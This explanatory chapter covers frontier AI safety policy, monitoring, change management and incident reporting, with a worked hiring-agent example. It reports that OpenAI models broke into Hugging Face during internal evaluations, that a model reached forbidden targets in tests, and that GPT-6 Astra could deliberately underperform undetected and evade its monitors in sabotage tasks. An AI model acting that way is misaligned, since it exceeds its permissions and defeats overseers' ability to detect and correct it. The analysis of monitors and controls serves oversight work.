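Other large developers have similar policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework provides for a safety case review before an external launch once a model reaches a relevant capability level. It also extended the review to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The new version relies heavily on regular risk reports, separates what Anthropic promises to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and weakens an earlier promise to pause if safeguards fell behind.

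### A release and a pause at OpenAI

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, although its own tests had shown that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra was also the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, OpenAI concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to release the model.

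The case rested mainly on Astra's behaviour. It refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to reach forbidden targets 56% of the time when run without production safeguards, and Astra never did. The strength of that result depends on the number of runs, since zero attempts in 100 runs would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3%. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra also received roughly half as many flags for more severe misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks.

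The evidence against release came from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors. Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected, and sometimes evaded the internal monitors during sabotage tasks. The Frontier Governance Framework has a tier for models that can "reliably evade detection", including by chain-of-thought monitors. It gives no figure for "reliably" and describes these tiers as exploratory, so OpenAI has a lot of freedom to decide whether a model belongs there.

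OpenAI combined several of the remedies open to the second company. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release, initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, and added monitoring of all external use with tools. The monitoring is a sensible second safeguard, but it partly depends on the same reasoning that had become less informative. The decision was defensible mainly because the alignment results were strong.

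Customers have to plan for the new monitoring too. If it pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task that runs through the API stops. If that happened in one of every 1,000 sessions of the hiring agent, 40 applicants a day would get no result. The second company should add a row for interrupted sessions to its table.

OpenAI was stricter with the long-running model, pausing access when limited internal use revealed the new failures. It restored limited access only after it had built new tests from the failures, improved the model's alignment on long tasks, added monitoring and given users more control. The company attributes the added risk to the model's persistence, which gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

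The pause shows that a developer can withdraw a model on its own initiative. Together, the two decisions suggest that OpenAI treats misbehaviour in use as a reason to hold a model back, but believes it can compensate for poor monitorability. Outsiders can't check how consistently it applies either standard, because it hasn't published a pass mark for them. The Dukakis Institute makes a similar complaint about the Critical rating for cybersecurity. It credits OpenAI with disclosing facts against its own interest, but points out that the company sets the threshold, owns the scale and carries out the assessment.

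### An incident before any release

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face while undergoing internal cybersecurity evaluations. The one mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a condition that applied only at release would not have covered it.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company had not extended the safeguards on its released models to all internal evaluations. Its chain-of-thought monitors already covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI says the monitoring system it had in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and software around the public version of ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack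 infrastructure in such tests.

With hindsight, OpenAI improved its monitor's ability to recognise this kind of behaviour, so the retrospective test may overstate how well the monitor would have done in July. cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* argues that chain-of-thought monitoring offers little practical protection, because detecting misbehaviour in one record is different from raising useful alarms across millions. The number of false alarms is a real obstacle, but cep's conclusion is too strong, since even an imperfect monitor would have given OpenAI a chance to intervene that it did not have.

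Even with a monitor, OpenAI would have needed a clear rule for when to stop the evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. Another team had noticed unauthorised activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant it was. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, who must respond, and who can stop a run or approve a restart.

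OpenAI has also moved several conditions to the development stage. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest run until 28 August, when new security requirements were in place. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes the safeguards OpenAI published in November. Models train without an internet connection, work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

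Conditions should apply from the moment a model can affect something real, which may be long before release. If engineers try out version 3.3 of the hiring agent with the monitor off and the real mail server connected, the agent can reject a real applicant during a test. The company should therefore have logging, monitoring and a stop rule working before the first internal test with live tools or real CVs.

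### Proposals for a shared threshold

A developer that holds a model back on its own bears all the disadvantages of the delay while its rivals continue. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that the company would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" but that broader interventions were required (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *An Alien Mind*). Sam Altman discussed a joint voluntary pause with rival laboratories that month, though the laboratories may find it hard to agree (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

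Competition is most likely to lower standards for monitorability, because if readable reasoning makes a model slower or less capable, a developer can gain an advantage by giving it up. According to Fortune (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard and warned that others might go further than OpenAI.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed such a standard in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want evolving limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with developers required to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model.

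OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests to judge when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If a model gave the two words of a short text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity would be √(2 × 8) = 4, as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words each time. The measure is simple, but it has weaknesses as a trigger. Developers could compare results only if they agreed on the test text and how to divide it into tokens. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at long tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text. And perplexity does not measure monitorability, so it could only determine when the monitorability check is due.

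The main objection to the proposal is that it gives no number for the first threshold and doesn't say what evidence a developer would need to pass. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a fair description of the current text, which no developer could violate, but it is less fair to the idea, because researchers already have tests of monitorability that could support a numerical threshold. A first version might require a monitor to catch 95% of planted sabotage with at most 1% false alarms, on cases that an outside body writes and keeps secret. Developers would dispute the figures, but an assessor could check whether a monitor met them.

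Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies than for their smaller rivals. Monitoring takes computing power, and a pause leaves researchers idle and delays products. A smaller developer might struggle to pay for both. A threshold that applies only to the most capable models would spare most smaller developers, but it would also let a company whose model is just below the threshold skip the safeguards.

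A voluntary agreement would bind only those who join, so both OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for federal rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) says that OpenAI seeks mandatory national requirements based on capability and supports state laws until Congress acts. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it said that federal law would address frontier safety better than a patchwork of state rules. Its July 2025 proposal centred on published safety frameworks and system cards, with penalties for false statements. Such a law would make developers keep and disclose their own rules. A capability threshold could stop a model whose developer wanted to continue, but the law would also have to name somebody outside the company to review the evidence and have the power to order a pause. OpenAI's proposal does not specify who that would be either.

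## Keeping to the conditions after release

A release decision covers one combination of model, instructions, tools, hosting and users. Suppose the second company repaired the failed item in its decision table and released agent 3.3 in the spring of 2028. The evidence for that release goes out of date as soon as an important part of the combination changes, even though the signed approval looks the same. The company must decide in advance which changes end the approval, watch for changes that nobody announces, and know whom to tell if a change causes harm.

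### Changes that should trigger new tests

This table gives a reasonable minimum for the hiring agent.

| What changes | Example | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer replaces it with a new version | All release tests, including those of the monitor |
| Instructions | The company rewrites the scoring prompt | Scores on a fixed set of applications; the monitor's test for unexplained low scores |
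| Tools | The agent gains permission to send rejections | All tests of permissions, logging and stopping the agent |
| Hosting | The company starts buying the same model through a cloud reseller | Logging and the fixed set of applications |
| Users | Many applicants start to send CVs in Polish | Accuracy and bias tests on Polish CVs |

A model can behave differently depending on which company hosts it, which is easy to overlook because its name stays the same. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, point out that Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's own interface does not. Hosts may also run a model at lower numerical precision to save computing power, and most don't disclose this. Retirement dates also differ between hosts. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own interface in April 2026, but Amazon's cloud service listed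 it for another 143 days. A company that wants to go back to an old version may therefore still find it on another host, though it should test that host's copy first.

### What the law counts as a change

Under EU law, a model update that made the agent less accurate for women would be a "substantial modification" unless the provider had foreseen it in its first conformity assessment. Read literally, this rule would let a provider avoid all reassessment by stating in one sentence that it foresees every future model update. An authority is unlikely to accept such a statement without specific tests for each expected update.

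Employers can also trigger these duties by modifying the system. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, whoever substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. An employer that replaced the scoring prompt with its own could become responsible for the conformity assessment, monitoring plan and incident reports for its version. The second company would no longer be the provider of that version but would have to provide information and technical access. It can avoid an unexpected change of provider by locking the prompt or requiring employers to ask before they change it.

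California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a model, but they set no threshold for what counts as substantial. They require new tests only if the developer's own framework does.

The EU's Code of Practice is much more specific. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories update their model report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for accepting the model's risks. The examples include:

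- one of the conditions that the developer listed in advance as ending its justification has come true;
- the model's abilities or behaviour have changed, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer;
- people use the model in materially different ways or build it into different systems;
- a serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one;
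- new findings suggest that the original tests were inaccurate.

A developer that deliberately changes its model must finish the risk assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. If the update is needed for another reason, the developer has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish them. It normally sends the AI Office the updated report, with a change log, within five business days of approving it internally. It can skip the usual six-monthly update if the model has not changed or if a more capable one will replace it within a month. According to the copy of the Code in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers also run lighter tests between full assessments, at points they set in advance, such as after a certain amount of time or training.

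The Code's list also works well for products, because most of its items are observable events. The second company assumed in its safety case that there would be at most 20 biased scores a day, so it can treat its approval as ended if the count goes higher. It should also retest after a serious incident at a competitor that uses the same model.

### What developers disclose about updates

All these rules depend on people knowing when a model has changed. Abraham and Bucknall examined whether outsiders can detect such changes. They define a silent update as a change that materially affects what users experience without public disclosure. It may be a new version of the model, a different safety filter, or a change in how the developer routes requests.

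Two researchers scored nine developers on 29 questions, using only public documents, terms of service and ordinary access to the models. The questions include whether customers can stay on an exact version, whether the change log describes changes in behaviour, and whether safety results specify the version tested. One researcher did the scoring, and the other then checked it against the evidence. They also scored seven hosts, companies that run other developers' models, on four separate questions.

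The developers averaged 16.4 points out of a possible 37. OpenAI had the most with 23, followed by Cohere with 22 and Anthropic with 20, while Meta came last with 8. Cohere's percentage was slightly higher than OpenAI's because two questions did not apply to Cohere, which has no comparable public chatbot. Six of the hosts met three of their four criteria and Fireworks AI met two.

All nine developers put versions or dates in their model names, and seven publish numerical safety results. But only five document a fixed version that customers can select, and only two publish a list of the exact versions behind general names such as "gpt-5". DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. None of the developers gives outsiders a way to verify that the model they are using is the one in the safety evaluation. For example, OpenAI's card for GPT-5 reports results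 for "gpt-5-thinking", while customers call dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the card doesn't link the two names. Anthropic came closest by stating that it evaluated the final released version of Claude Opus 4.7, although some of the results are the highest scores across several internal versions.

The study shows that a customer usually has to trust the developer's claim that a version hasn't changed. Because it measures disclosure, it can't show how often silent updates happen, and it documents no case of a developer altering a version it had promised to keep fixed. The host Replicate partly solves this problem by identifying each version with a hash and keeping old versions available, so an evaluator can record the hash and later request the same version. The customer still has to trust Replicate to run the version that the hash refers to.

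Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing vague terms such as "material change" with three triggers:

- A large shift in abilities or refusals, or a new dangerous capability, would require a full re-evaluation.
- A measurable drift in answers to a large set of fixed prompts would require updated documentation.
- Any change to a component such as the system prompt, safety filter, tools or routing would require a logged disclosure within a fixed time.

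The rule on components is the most practical, because a developer knows when it has replaced a filter and nobody has to agree on a threshold. The other two depend on numbers that Abraham and Bucknall offer only as illustrations, and developers could tune their models to whichever prompts a regulator chose. The proposal also works poorly for open-weight models, because anyone can modify them after release.

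They also want legal protection for outsiders who test models in good faith. Six of the nine developers have terms that prohibit benchmarking or could discourage it, such as bans on using the model to build a competing product. The second company is unlikely to get into trouble for testing its own agent, but its contract should explicitly allow repeated tests.

### Detecting an unannounced update

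The second company's log records both the model it requested and the version that answered, so a simple rule can raise an alert when the version name changes. Requesting a fixed version instead of a general name prevents many unexpected changes. But the developer assigns the name, and a new filter could change the agent's behaviour without changing the name, so the company also needs to test the behaviour.

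It could write 100 pairs of applications that are identical except that one applicant in each pair took a year of parental leave, and have the agent assess all 200 every night. A few pairs will differ by chance. Suppose that on a normal night the applicant who took leave loses the recommendation in two pairs and is the only one to get it in two others. One night the figures are 14 and 2. If leave made no difference, each of the 16 unequal pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of a split at least this uneven would be:

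2 × (120 + 16 + 1) / 2^16 ≈ 0.004

The numbers in brackets count the ways to get 14, 15 or 16 out of 16, and the 2 accounts for equally uneven splits in the other direction. The result is strong evidence of a change, but a company that tested five characteristics every night at this threshold could still get about eight false alarms a year, so it should run a second set of pairs before alerting anyone. Testing five characteristics would take 1,000 sessions a night, or 2.5% of the agent's traffic.

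The nightly test would miss a small bias. With 100 pairs and four chance differences, the margin of error is about four percentage points, so the company still has to compare outcomes for real applicants over longer periods.

Fixed applications also help locate the cause of a fall in scores, because they stay the same while real applicants change. If real applicants' scores fall but the fixed ones don't, the company should look at its applicants and vacancies. If the fixed scores fall too, it can send the same texts straight to the model, without the agent's tools and documents. If the fall persists, it points to the developer or the host; otherwise, it points to the company's own changes.

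### Who has to report an incident, and how fast

An update that harms people may also create a duty to report. The table follows the legal texts and takes SB 53's deadlines from Counsel Stack's copy. For Illinois, it relies on the law firms Wilson Sonsini and Morrison Foerster, the latter in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

| Rule | What counts | Who reports to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
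| AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Provider of a high-risk system to the market surveillance authority where the incident occurred, or to the AI Office if it supervises the system | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" |
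| EU Code of Practice | The same harms if the model contributed to them, and serious cybersecurity breaches | Signatory to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 15 days after learning of the model's involvement; 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Frontier developer to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
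| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | Frontier developer to the new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after it has reason to believe an incident occurred; 24 hours for imminent risk |
| Illinois | Critical safety incident | Frontier developer to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours after it has reason to believe an incident occurred; 24 hours for imminent risk |

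The 24-hour warnings in the three states go to whichever authority can deal with the danger, such as the police.

The European deadlines are outer limits, because Article 73 requires a provider to report immediately once it has established that its system probably caused the incident. The provider may send an incomplete report first. The shortest deadline, two days, covers widespread infringements, which are, broadly, unlawful conduct that harms people in several member states. This deadline could easily apply to a hiring tool, so a provider with customers across Europe should plan for it. An employer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider and then the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, the reporting duty passes to the employer.

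The Code also requires updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days after the developer resolves it. The first report covers the harm, the chain of events and the response, and the analysis of causes can follow later. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's form for these reports has no field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. The Commission published a draft form and guidance for Article 73 in September 2025 (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

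The American definition is much narrower. The text from the New York State Senate defines a critical safety incident as any of the following: theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that leads to death or injury, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) gives the last two as examples for California. Theft of a model's weights alone would not count if nobody was hurt. The break-in at Hugging Face fits the Code's five-day category, although lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers internal tests. The state definitions would probably not cover the break-in unless the model had deceived OpenAI, and they don't cover biased hiring.

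New York's duty to report incidents begins on 1 January 2027. As with transparency reports, developers should be ready to report incidents in Illinois from the same date. However, Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) lists many of the act's duties as starting in 2028, and Davis Wright Tremaine's summary appears to include incident reporting among them.

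### What regulators have published so far

Regulators have published very little about the incidents reported to them. California's annual reports have not begun, and the state's list of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed only due dates when last copied in August. New York's first report is due in 2028. Both states' reports will give only anonymised and combined information, so readers may learn how many incidents occurred but not which models were involved.

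In Europe, national authorities must pass all reports of serious incidents to the Commission, but Article 73 does not require anyone to publish them. For now, the public depends mainly on companies' accounts and on journalists. Members of the public can send reports to the state offices in New York and, according to the bill digest reproduced by Sidley Austin, in California. New York's office may review these reports but doesn't have to.

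### An incident from alert to renewed approval

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes how the company detects, triages, investigates and reports incidents, but sets no time limits for these steps. A smaller company needs such limits even more, because the legal deadlines run while it is still working out what happened. In this invented incident, an update makes the hiring agent reject qualified applicants who have taken parental leave, most of them women.

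| Step | When (2028) | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's update reaches the agent | Monday 8 May, 11:00 | None in the contract |
| A second test confirms the nightly alarm | Monday, 20:30 | One hour after the first test (company rule) |
| Staff stop the agent | Monday, 20:39 | 15 minutes (company rule) |
| The agent restarts on the old version | Monday, 22:00 | Only after a normal test result |
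| Investigators finish the log search | Tuesday, 01:00 | Six hours (company rule) |
| The company tells the developer and employers | Tuesday, 08:00 | 12 hours (contract) |
| The company sends its first report to the authorities | Wednesday 10 May, 12:00 | Two days for a widespread infringement, otherwise 15 |
| The authorities take appropriate measures | By 17 May | Seven days after the report (Article 73) |
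| The developer reports to the AI Office | By 24 May | 15 days (Code of Practice) |
| The company approves the new version | 13 June | None |

The agent requests the model by its general name, so it starts using the new version at once. The version change raises an alert, but the company treats updates as routine and leaves it until the next morning. The nightly test then shows the split of 14 to 2, a second set of pairs confirms it, and the engineer on duty stops the agent. By then the agent has run about 16,000 sessions on the new version. If the alert had started the test automatically, it would have run about 1,100.

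**Rollback.** The developer still offers the old version, which passes the nightly test, so the company can restart the agent under its existing approval. If the developer had withdrawn that version, the agent would have had to stay off. Before switching, the company saves the agent's settings and a set of answers from the new version. Under Article 73, a provider must tell the authorities before it investigates by altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. A rollback to protect applicants is not obviously an investigation, but experimenting with the scoring prompt would be, so the engineers should leave the prompt alone until the company has sent its first report.

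The event log lists every session that used the new version, but it doesn't show who took parental leave. Investigators open the text store under a case number and find 960 applicants who did. They rescore these applicants with the old version, which recommends 115 whom the new version did not. This agrees with the test, in which a net 12 of 100 applicants lost a recommendation. On Tuesday morning reviewers read the 115 files, which takes almost ten hours of staff time, and judge that 100 of the applicants were qualified. Employers had already rejected 40 of them.

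The company sends the 100 names to employers, who can then correct the scores and reopen the 40 rejected applications. It sends the developer the version names, trace numbers and invented test pairs, which contain no personal data. The developer can now look for the same fault among its other customers. If it has signed the Code and its model has systemic risk, its own 15-day period has started.

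The second company has customers in several member states, so it reports within the two-day limit to the authority in each country where applicants were disadvantaged. A court might take years to decide whether the scores broke equality law, so the company should report what it knows now and mark the findings as preliminary. The authorities must pass the report to the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, and can order corrections or take the agent off the market.

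**Renewed approval.** The developer supplies a corrected version in June. The second company repeats every test in its release table, since the update may also have affected its monitor, and adds a test with 2,000 new pairs. The agent passes this test if the disadvantage from parental leave is below two percentage points, with 95% confidence. Applicants who took leave do worse in 42 pairs and better in 34, a net difference of 0.4 points with a margin of error of about 0.9, so the agent passes. The company had described model updates and their tests in its first conformity assessment, so it probably doesn't need a new one. The people who signed the original release sign again, and this time the approval names the exact model version that the agent must request.
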